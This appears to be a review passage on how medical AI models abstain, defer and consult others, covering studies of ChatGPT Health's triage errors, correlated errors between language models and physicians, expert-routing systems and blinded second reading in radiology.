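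A set with one option indicates that the model is confident, and a larger set indicates that it is uncertain. Over many similar questions, the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

Adding the option to abstain enlarged these sets much more than removing key details did. Part of this increase may occur simply because the sets can contain one more option. Even so, a model whose sets barely change when essential facts are missing has little basis for asking for them. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Turning on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen models made them abstain slightly less.

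Human annotators also reviewed a sample of the questions with missing details and judged abstention appropriate in 77.55% of them. The model abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where it should have. Of its abstentions, 71.43% were appropriate, and Machcha and colleagues conclude from this that it rarely abstains unnecessarily.

This conclusion is too generous. If abstention is appropriate in 77.55% of cases, a model that abstained at random would do so appropriately about 77.55% of the time, so this one did no better than chance. The three percentages match a sample of 49 cases, in which the model would have abstained in 5 of the 38 that called for it and 2 of the 11 that didn't. Such a small sample shows little except that the model seldom abstained. Newer models have also overtaken those the benchmark tested, such as GPT-4.1.

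### Why abstention can harm patients with rare diseases

According to Tang and Chen's review, calibration varies between medical specialties, and deferral tends to move errors around instead of removing them. This could hurt patients with a rare disease. Suppose 900 patients have a common disease and 100 have a rare one that often looks like it. The model gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence when the rare disease looks like a typical case of the common one, but has low confidence and is usually right when an unusual sign points to the rare disease.

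| Patients | Model's confidence | Number of patients | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease | High | 800 | 760 |
| Common disease | Low | 100 | 60 |
| Rare disease | High | 60 | 0 |
| Rare disease | Low | 40 | 32 |

If the model answers every case, it is right on 85.2% of them. If it answers only when its confidence is high, its accuracy on the cases it answers rises to 88.4%, but among patients with the rare disease it falls from 32% to zero. The 40 low-confidence cases go to a physician. If the physician recognises the rare disease in only half of them, 20 patients get the right diagnosis, compared with 32 if the model had answered.

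Doku's condition for a useful threshold is that accuracy must not be higher where confidence is lower. Here the condition holds for all 1,000 patients together but fails for the rare disease. A hospital would have to check it for each disease separately, and it has the fewest past cases of the diseases where the check matters most. The 90% guarantee of conformal prediction has the same weakness, because it is an average and coverage can be much lower for a small group.

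### Waiting or committing during a conversation

In a consultation, unlike in an exam question, the facts arrive gradually, so low confidence at the start is normal and is no reason to hand the case over. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a model to follow a conversation between a patient and clinicians and decide, after every two utterances, whether to name a diagnosis or wait. They call waiting "defer", but nobody else takes over the case, and the model cannot ask questions.

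The main difficulty is that a recorded conversation comes with a final diagnosis but no label for the moment when the evidence became sufficient. Ge and colleagues estimate that moment and then train on it:

1. A first model, trained on complete conversations, guesses the diagnosis eight times at each point. The estimated moment is the earliest point after the opening exchanges from which at least six of the eight guesses are right at every later point.
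2. They retrain this model on the parts of the conversations after that moment and estimate again. They repeat this as long as accuracy does not fall and the moment keeps getting earlier.
3. The final model learns to output "defer" before the moment and the diagnosis from then on.
4. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its behaviour, then refines the timing. A correct first diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4.5, and never giving one costs 1.5. Further scores reward speed and staying with a correct diagnosis.

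These scores imply a confidence threshold for giving a diagnosis. On the accuracy score alone, giving a diagnosis is better than never giving one if the chance of being right is above 55%. With the other scores included, the threshold at the very end of a conversation is about 36%. The penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 4.5 points whether the patient has a heart attack or a sprain, so the training doesn't account for how dangerous each mistake is.

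Ge and colleagues tested the system on 60 transcribed simulations of ambulance calls and 69 conversations from history-taking exams. DoC, the confidence threshold and the separate estimator in the table all use Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, released in July and September 2026, ran with their thinking modes off and were given only a prompt that let them abstain. The last two columns show how often a system waited when its best guess was wrong or committed when it was right.

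| How the system decides when to commit | First diagnosis correct, ambulance | First diagnosis correct, history-taking | Wait-or-commit choice correct, ambulance | Wait-or-commit choice correct, history-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 50% | 53.9% | 40.6% | 74.9% | 40.9% |
| Separate estimator (ASPIRE) | 71.1% | 40.1% | 57.8% | 41.8% |
| Prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 53.6% | 77.7% | 56.4% |
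| Prompt, GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 48.8% | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| DoC | 76.7% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 61.8% |

The fixed confidence threshold made the model diagnose too early. It was right 75.6% of the time after hearing a whole ambulance conversation, but only 53.9% of its first diagnoses were right. The separate estimator was little better than chance at deciding when to wait in the ambulance conversations, and worse than chance in the history-taking ones. The two large models did better than chance with only a prompt, which suggests that models have become better at abstaining since those tested in MedAbstain, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

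On average, DoC gave its first diagnosis 22% of the way through the ambulance calls and 38.5% of the way through the history-taking conversations. Its advantage over Claude Opus 5 in choosing when to wait was no larger than the variation between runs on the ambulance calls, and somewhat clearer on the history-taking conversations. After DoC committed to a diagnosis, 16.4% of its later outputs were wrong on the ambulance calls and 48.3% on the history-taking conversations. These were the lowest error rates of any system in the study, but the history-taking rate is still too high for DoC to be ready to advise anyone.

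Ge and colleagues also asked a clinician with emergency medical technician certification to diagnose the 60 ambulance cases under the same conditions. DoC was more accurate than the clinician 30% of the way through each case (70.0% against 61.7%) but less accurate at the end (80.0% against 90.0%). The clinician, now knowing the correct diagnoses, then rated DoC's outputs as helpful in 35 cases, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. One person's ratings in hindsight are weak evidence of either help or harm, but a third of cases is a lot of potential harm. Ten of the 25 neutral or harmful ratings concerned when DoC committed or its failure to commit.

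### Recognising urgency: the Mount Sinai test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers led from Mount Sinai in New York began the study reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They gave ChatGPT Health, then running on gpt-5-mini in thinking mode, 60 written cases in 16 variants each. For each one, it had to choose how urgently the patient needed care, on a four-level scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned misleading comments, such as a friend's reassurance that the symptoms were nothing serious.

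It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of responses to non-urgent cases.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four cases, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the case. The error rate in the four original cases is therefore a poor estimate of how many emergencies it would miss in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress.

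In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Sending a patient to hospital shouldn't require proof. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier worked example, anyone with more than about a 5% chance of an emergency should go.

OpenAI objected to the study's method. Its spokesperson told Medical Economics that the chatbot is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports a similar objection, that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but people with emergencies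 will still use it.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original prompt required the model to choose a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions. The researchers ran the same 60 cases, without the 16 variants, on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the under-triage rates on the four emergency cases.

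| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Prose | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 20.8% |

Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted the prose answers into letters. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made the next step depend on information the model did not have.

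Such advice is sensible when a case may be urgent and lacks information, but it leaves the last step to the patient. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model triaged well on its own but much worse when real people supplied the information. Some people left out details or misinterpreted the model's first answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment in this field is a test with follow-up turns in which the patient's replies are scripted in advance.

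The replication weakens the 51.6% figure but does not show that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies reliably. The clinician who audited the replication did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department, although the three physicians at Mount Sinai had agreed that the patient did. But the replication tested other models, and only on the basic version of each case. In a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the two emergency cases that listed only symptoms. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 16 of 32 responses. Some models therefore often under-triage these cases, and small changes in the story affect whether they do. Nobody appears to have published a retest of ChatGPT Health.

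Newer models did better on other cases, but their results were still uneven. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses about respiratory problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50.

### An escalation rule in a patient-facing service

ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard meant to connect users with a human. When a user appears to be at risk of suicide, it shows a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American service. The banner does not transfer the conversation, so the user still has to contact the lifeline.

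Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. They wrote each scenario with and without medical findings, which made 14 cases, and collected 224 responses. The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 cases, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, even though having a method in mind indicates higher risk.

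One scenario described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal lab results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. A written rule based only on the patient's statement would have shown the banner all 32 times, and a developer could have confirmed this before launch by adding irrelevant details to a test message.

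## Choosing the consultant: another run, another model or a physician

A system that has decided to consult can run the same model again, ask a different model, or ask a physician. A consultant improves a decision only by being right where the first diagnostician is wrong, so the most accurate consultant is not necessarily the best choice.

### Voting and unanimity

Suppose three diagnosticians each say whether a patient has a clot in the lungs, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one being wrong makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases.

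Now suppose the three share one answer in half of all cases, perhaps because they are copies of one model, and answer independently in the other half. The majority is right in 80% of the first half and 89.6% of the second, or 84.8% overall. Three independent diagnosticians who were each right only about 75% of the time would do about as well.

| | Independent errors | One shared answer in half of cases |
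|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 98.5% | 86.3% |
| All three agree on a wrong answer | 0.8% | 10.4% |

Sharing answers lowers the majority's accuracy by about five points, but it reduces the reliability of unanimous answers far more. If a hospital acted on unanimous answers and sent the rest to a physician, sharing would halve the physician's workload but raise unanimous mistakes from 8 to 104 per 1,000 patients.

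In both scenarios, a two-to-one split among the diagnosticians is weak evidence, because the majority is then right 80% of the time, the same as a single diagnostician.

Real cases usually have more than two possible diagnoses, so two diagnosticians can both be wrong but name different diseases. Someone can then notice the disagreement and review the case, but if both name the same wrong disease, the second opinion seems to confirm the first.

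### Physicians and models on the same 2,133 cases

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, the online platform that also supplied the cases for Barnett and colleagues' study of merged differentials. Physicians, more than half of them residents, had submitted 40,762 differentials for these cases. The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4 each to rank its five most probable diagnoses for every case.

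The answers were free text, so they needed some processing before anyone could combine them:

1. Software standardises each typed diagnosis (plurals, spelling, acronyms) and looks for an entry with exactly the same words in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'.
2. For the rest, a model trained on medical text finds the entry closest in meaning. It matched "HIV disease" to "HIV infection", for example.
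3. Each diagnosis earns points for its place on a list: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.
4. The software multiplies the points by a weight for the diagnostician, adds them up across the group, and ranks the diagnoses by their totals.

Suppose a physician ranks pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, while a model ranks pneumonia first, heart failure second and pulmonary embolism third. With equal weights, pneumonia scores highest, with 1.5 points to pulmonary embolism's 1.33. If the physician's weight is twice the model's, pulmonary embolism scores highest, with 2.33 points to pneumonia's 2.

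Zöller and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested the groups on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Each diagnostician started with a weight of 1. Whenever a diagnostician was right on a training case, their weight rose by the fraction of the group that was wrong. In a group of three, the increase was 2/3 for being right alone, 1/3 for being right with one other, and zero if all three were right. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

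Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models combined were more accurate than 85% of physicians. Adding one physician's list to any of the models still improved its accuracy. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also improved the group's accuracy. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

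Combining only models was less useful. The group of five models had the right diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model did, but its first choice was right about as often as the best model's.

The reason for the gains from mixing is in the cases that one side missed entirely:

| Who left the diagnosis off the list | Share of cases | Who then named it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
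| A model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| A model | 34–54% | Five physicians combined | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | A model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% | A model | 17–32% |

The ranges run across the five models. When a physician named a diagnosis that a model had missed, the physician usually ranked it first.

Zöller and colleagues conclude that physicians and models make different kinds of errors, but their figures also imply that the two miss many of the same cases. The best model missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases and a single physician in 49%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases, but the actual figure works out at about 24%. That model and a group of five physicians both missed it in about 15%, twice what independence would give. Some cases are probably hard for everyone, and pooling physicians' diagnoses removes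 individual slips but leaves those cases unsolved.

Zöller and colleagues found that when both diagnosticians ranked a wrong diagnosis first, two models were more likely to have picked the same one than a model and a physician were. The gap between the two kinds of pair was wider on these cases than on cases overall. A second model is therefore more likely than a physician to confirm a first model's mistake. Physicians and models also agreed less often when both were wrong than in general, but that would be true of almost any two diagnosticians, since a case has one or a few right answers and thousands of wrong ones.

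The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians. The models had to list five diagnoses, while a physician could stop at one, so physicians missed some diagnoses only because their lists were shorter. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect. Software combined the lists afterwards, so the study does not show how physicians respond to a model's list.

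Newer models have overtaken all five of the models tested, and a physician probably has less to add to a better model. The study's own results suggest this, since a single physician supplied the diagnosis that the weakest model had missed in about 20% of all cases, but only about 10% for the best model. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis with current models. The closest study is *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tested a clinical AI system called Doctorina on 150 primary care cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis was wrong in 27 of them, and at least one of the general-purpose language models in the comparison was right in 19 of those 27. The newer systems therefore don't always fail on the same cases, but consulting the other models would probably correct fewer than 19 errors, because someone would have to know which model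 to believe.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Two studies from 2025 measured shared errors across far more models, using general multiple-choice exams. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. The average pair agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

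Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared errors, because exam writers design wrong options to be tempting and people answering independently would also converge on them. For a hospital, though, the cause of the shared errors hardly matters. When an illness looks like a more common one, the common diagnosis is also a tempting wrong answer, and two models that both choose it are a poor check on each other.

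Choosing a consultant model from a different company reduces agreement on errors less than one might hope. On the HuggingFace data, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both got wrong. Company names can also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection between the two.

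Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models agree often just by being right. Consider two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on 65.3% of the questions: 64% where both are right and 1.3% where both happen to pick the same wrong option. The measure is

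(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 80% of the questions, the score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues' full version, called CAPA, uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final answer.

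The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. This makes it harder to choose a second model as a check, because the most accurate candidates are also the most likely to make the same mistakes as the first model.

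Shared errors also distort grading. A model that grades another model's answers without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tried as graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67%. A hospital that uses one model to audit another's diagnoses should expect the audit to be too lenient on mistakes the two models share.

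The models in both studies are old, but the pattern may persist in newer ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but no vote could identify which one. These results may not hold in medicine.

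*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) reports a smaller test on medical text, in which two models judged whether sentences from published case reports described a harmful drug reaction. BioBERT is a small classifier trained on biomedical text, and GPT-5-nano is a small general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The reported accuracies imply that, of 500 test sentences, BioBERT got 26 wrong, GPT-5-nano got 83 wrong, and 16 of these were the same sentences. If the models' errors were independent, they would have shared about four. GPT-5-nano was right on 83% of all the sentences but on only 10 of the 26 that BioBERT got wrong, even though the two models are built and trained very differently.

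### Comparing the candidates

Running the same model again helps only with mistakes it does not make every time. Suppose a model is always right on 60 cases out of 100, right 80% of the time on another 25, and always wrong on the last 15. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A majority vote of three runs raises this to 82.4%, and no number of runs can raise it above 85%. Voting would lower accuracy on cases where the model is usually wrong but occasionally right. Repeated runs are better for finding unstable answers than for correcting consistent mistakes.

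A different model can correct some of those confident mistakes, even if it is less accurate overall. Kondadadi and Ortega trained a simple rule to predict when BioBERT was likely to be wrong, based on its uncertainty and the wording of the sentence. Sending the 7% of sentences that the rule selected to GPT-5-nano raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8%, while sending a random 7% lowered it to 93.8%. The improvement was only five sentences out of 500, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it fits the CoDoC result on tuberculosis, where radiologists who were less accurate than the AI still helped on selected cases.

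A second experiment, on the outcomes of treatments described in hospital discharge summaries, showed a larger gain, but its answer key came from two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. Kondadadi and Ortega kept only the cases on which the two models agreed, so any error they shared became the "correct" answer. A domain expert checked 139 of the labels and found no mistakes, which makes widespread errors unlikely. But excluding the disagreements also removed many of the contested cases, where a second opinion would probably matter most.

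A physician is the slowest and most expensive consultant but shares fewer errors with a model than another model does. In Zöller and colleagues' study, physicians had to work from the same written vignettes as the models. A physician at the bedside can examine the patient and notice that the text is wrong, as physicians did in the formal consultations that Burden and colleagues studied. A real consultant's errors are therefore probably more independent of the model's than the vignette results suggest.

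| Consultant | Errors shared with the first model | Accuracy | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, another run | Nearly all, except for unstable answers | Same as the first | Seconds | One more run |
| A different model | Many, especially if both models are accurate | Better or worse, depending on the task | Seconds | Ranges from very little to many times the first model's |
| One physician | Fewer than between two models | Below most of the models on Zöller and colleagues' written cases | Minutes to days | High |
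| Several physicians combined | Mostly the hardest cases | Above a single physician | As long as the slowest takes | Highest |

The added cost of a second model depends on the first. Kondadadi and Ortega assumed that a call to the language model costs 50 times as much as one to BioBERT and takes 850 milliseconds instead of 12. With 7% of the sentences deferred to the language model, the average time was 71 milliseconds. No clinician would notice that delay, whereas a hospital has to ration its physicians' time.

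The expected-loss rule can put these differences on one scale. Suppose the better consultant in the earlier example is a physician, who has 90% sensitivity and adds 1 to the loss when consulted. The other consultant is a second model, which has 60% sensitivity because it shares the first model's blind spot, but consulting it adds nothing to the loss. The second model gives the lowest expected loss when the probability of disease is between 0.8% and 3.3%, and the physician does when it is between 3.3% and 24%.

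### Measuring the overlap in one hospital

To use this reasoning, a hospital needs to know how often its own physicians and its chosen model are wrong on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit to measure this. Physicians record their diagnoses before seeing the model's output, the model gets the same information, and reviewers score both against a reference. The reviewers then count the cases where both were right, only the physician was wrong, only the model was wrong, and both were wrong. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital using such a model that has published these four counts for its own cases.

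Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with invented figures for 1,000 cases. The physician alone is wrong in 80 cases, the model alone in 60, and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as expected. As an example threshold, they suggest rejecting a model if this ratio is above 1.2.

That threshold seems too strict. In the invented hospital, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases where the physician is wrong, so the hospital would reject a model that could catch 84% of its physicians' errors. The pairs in Zöller and colleagues' study would fail too, with ratios of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 for single physicians, even though combining the members of a pair improved on both. The audit would also need to be very large. Amoei and colleagues themselves calculate that a pair with perfectly independent errors would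 pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, because the estimate of the ratio is so imprecise.

A hospital could instead base its threshold on the 84% and weigh it against the cases where only the model is wrong. The four counts give both numbers. Amoei and colleagues also recommend a separate, tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm, which makes sense at any main threshold. But an audit may again contain too few such cases. If they make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 contains about ten.

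### Choosing among several experts

So far "a physician" has meant any physician, but a hospital usually has several, with different strengths and different workloads. Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, built a system that decides both whether to defer and to whom, for photographs of the retina that may show glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. It chooses among a diagnostic AI and up to 12 experts:

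1. The diagnostic AI, which stays as it is, estimates the probability of glaucoma.
2. The router receives this probability along with the AI's uncertainty, the quality of the photograph, how much it differs from the AI's training images, and two measurements of the optic nerve that clinicians use to judge glaucoma.
3. One part of the router estimates the probability that the case should go to a human. Another part divides that probability among the experts who are available, and unavailable experts always get zero.
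4. The case goes to the option with the highest probability, either the AI or one named expert, and that answer is final.

In training, a missed glaucoma case has a loss of 2, a false alarm has a loss of 1.5, and each expert has a cost. Extra penalties apply when the router defers too many cases overall or sends too many to one person.

Step 4 can leave a case with the AI even when the router assigns a higher probability to deferral. Suppose deferral has a 60% probability, but three experts are equally suitable. Each expert gets 20%, so the AI keeps the case with 40%. Deciding whether to defer before choosing an expert would avoid this.

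The totals below follow from the sensitivities and specificities that Zhan reports for 899 test photographs, 133 of them from patients with glaucoma.

| | AI alone | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 96.0% |
| Missed glaucoma | 9 | 15 |
| False alarms | 211 | 21 |
| Cases sent to an expert | 0% | 43.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the router raising 190 fewer false alarms, but it also missed six more patients. The router is still better unless a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Zhan's losses weight the two almost equally, so a hospital that worries more about blindness would have to retrain the router with its own losses.

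Zhan also varied the limit on deferrals. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 89.7% when the target limit was 25% of cases and 94.2% when it was 40%. Higher limits added less than a percentage point. When Zhan removed the experts' costs and the other penalties, the router sent 96% of cases to experts and was slightly less accurate than the full version. The penalties for overloading one expert reduced the busiest expert's share of deferred cases from 49% to 37%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

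However, only five of the 12 experts, those in the Indian photograph collection CHAKSU, had recorded their own diagnoses. The other seven came from a second collection, and Zhan generated their diagnoses from their outlines of the optic nerve and the true answer, requiring a minimum number to be right on each photograph. For the third collection, Zhan copied expert diagnoses from similar-looking photographs with the same true answer. An expert counted as "available" if the data contained a diagnosis from that expert, so availability did not reflect physicians' schedules in a hospital.

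The CHAKSU results are therefore the most informative. On its 336 test photographs, the router raised accuracy from 73.2% to 95.8% while deferring about half of the cases, but missed glaucoma rose from 4 to 8 of 51 patients. An older method, which separately predicts whether the AI and each expert will be right, made more errors but used less expert time. Its combined penalty for errors and expert time was slightly lower (0.175 per case against 0.188). With real experts, Zhan's more elaborate router had no clear advantage over estimating how often each expert is right on similar cases.

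## Handing over the case: what the consultant sees, and in what order

A consultant who usually makes different mistakes from the first diagnostician can still repeat the first one's error if the request for advice leaves out the fact that matters or names the answer the sender expects. The physician or program writing the handover has four choices to make.

| Choice | Reason for the first option | Reason for the second option |
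|---|---|---|
| Full record or summary | The consultant can find facts that the sender overlooked or got wrong | Reading takes less time, and the main facts stand out |
| Open question or proposed diagnosis | The consultant considers more possibilities | The consultant can test one idea and answer quickly |
| First opinion hidden or shown | Agreement counts as evidence, because the consultant had nothing to copy | The consultant can criticise the reasoning and build on what is right |
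| Doubts stated or left out | The consultant knows which findings do not fit | The request is shorter, and the sender's worries do not narrow the search |

A question like "Could this be treatment failure?" reveals the sender's opinion even if the sender hides it everywhere else. A full record usually reveals it too, because physicians write their diagnoses into the notes. A summary hides more, but senders tend to select facts that fit their own theory. About half of the curbside questions that Burden and colleagues studied in Denver contained faulty information. One compromise is to give the consultant the history, the examination and the test results, but hold back the sender's assessment until the consultant has answered.

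### Blinded second reading in radiology

Radiology faced the same choice long before language models existed. When two readers examine each mammogram, the second can either see the first reader's decision (unblinded reading) or not see it (blinded reading). *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two using the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. For 34% of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision.

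Among women at their first screening, when the first reader recalled a woman for more tests, the second reader also recalled her an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. The second readers therefore seem to have copied some recalls but no clearances, perhaps because a recall suggests that there is something on the image to find.

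At these centres, one or more further readers arbitrated disagreements, while two matching recalls usually brought the woman back for tests. A second reader who copied the first reader's recall could therefore prevent arbitration. Second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when blinded and 33.0% when unblinded. If blinding explains the whole difference, about 2,200 of the 39,407 women whom first readers recalled under unblinded reading missed an arbitration they would otherwise have had.

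After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women under blinded reading and 4.16% under unblinded reading. Of those recalled, 22.1% and 20.6% respectively had cancer. Sensitivity was almost the same (82.4% and 82.6%). These differences are small, and blinding may not explain all of them, because the centres were not randomly assigned to a method. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, and copying by the second reader cannot explain that.

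In a Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues summarise, blinding raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and sensitivity from 76% to 83%. The Dutch programme alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading, so differences between centres are a less likely explanation. It also recalled every woman whose readers disagreed. Blinding produces more disagreements, which led to more tests in the Netherlands and more arbitration in England. A hospital that hides the first opinion therefore has to decide how to handle the extra disagreements.

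The extra recalls are also less likely to reveal cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) found that, on 99,013 mammograms, a blinded second reader added 612 recalls and 82 detected cancers to the first reader's totals. That is about 7.5 recalls per cancer, compared with 4.8 for the first reader.

### Whether the physician or the AI answers first

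A physician and a language model can each influence the other, so it matters whose opinion comes first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, analysed the case, then set its diagnoses beside the physician's, marked where they agreed and criticised each one. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

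- In the AI-first arm, physicians gave the case to the AI and could read its analysis before answering.
- In the AI-second arm, physicians answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written.

Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it on a 19-point scale that covered the differential, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

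| Who answered | Physicians | Graded cases | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians, with the AI second | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians, with the AI first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

Physicians did better with either order than with ordinary resources. However, the 75% comes from the AI-second physicians' own first answers, not from a separate group. Their seven-point gain therefore includes whatever they would have gained from looking at the case again.

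The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. Neither group of physicians outscored the AI alone, although the paper reports the AI's score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results section.

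The AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are worth four of the 19 points, or about a third of a point higher per case. The reported p-value of 0.026 probably overstates the evidence, because the test treated cases from the same physician as independent.

An AI-first advantage could also arise simply because the AI scored higher than the physicians did unaided, so any order that led them to adopt more of its answers would have raised their scores. With a weaker AI, adopting more of its answers would be automation bias and would lower their scores. Even with this stronger AI, reading its opinion second made these decisions worse in 12 cases, though it improved them in 52.

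The gains are still larger than in the earlier trial that used the same cases, where ordinary access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the structured comparison of the two opinions. Their physicians were also more used to generative AI, as 8% had never tried it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

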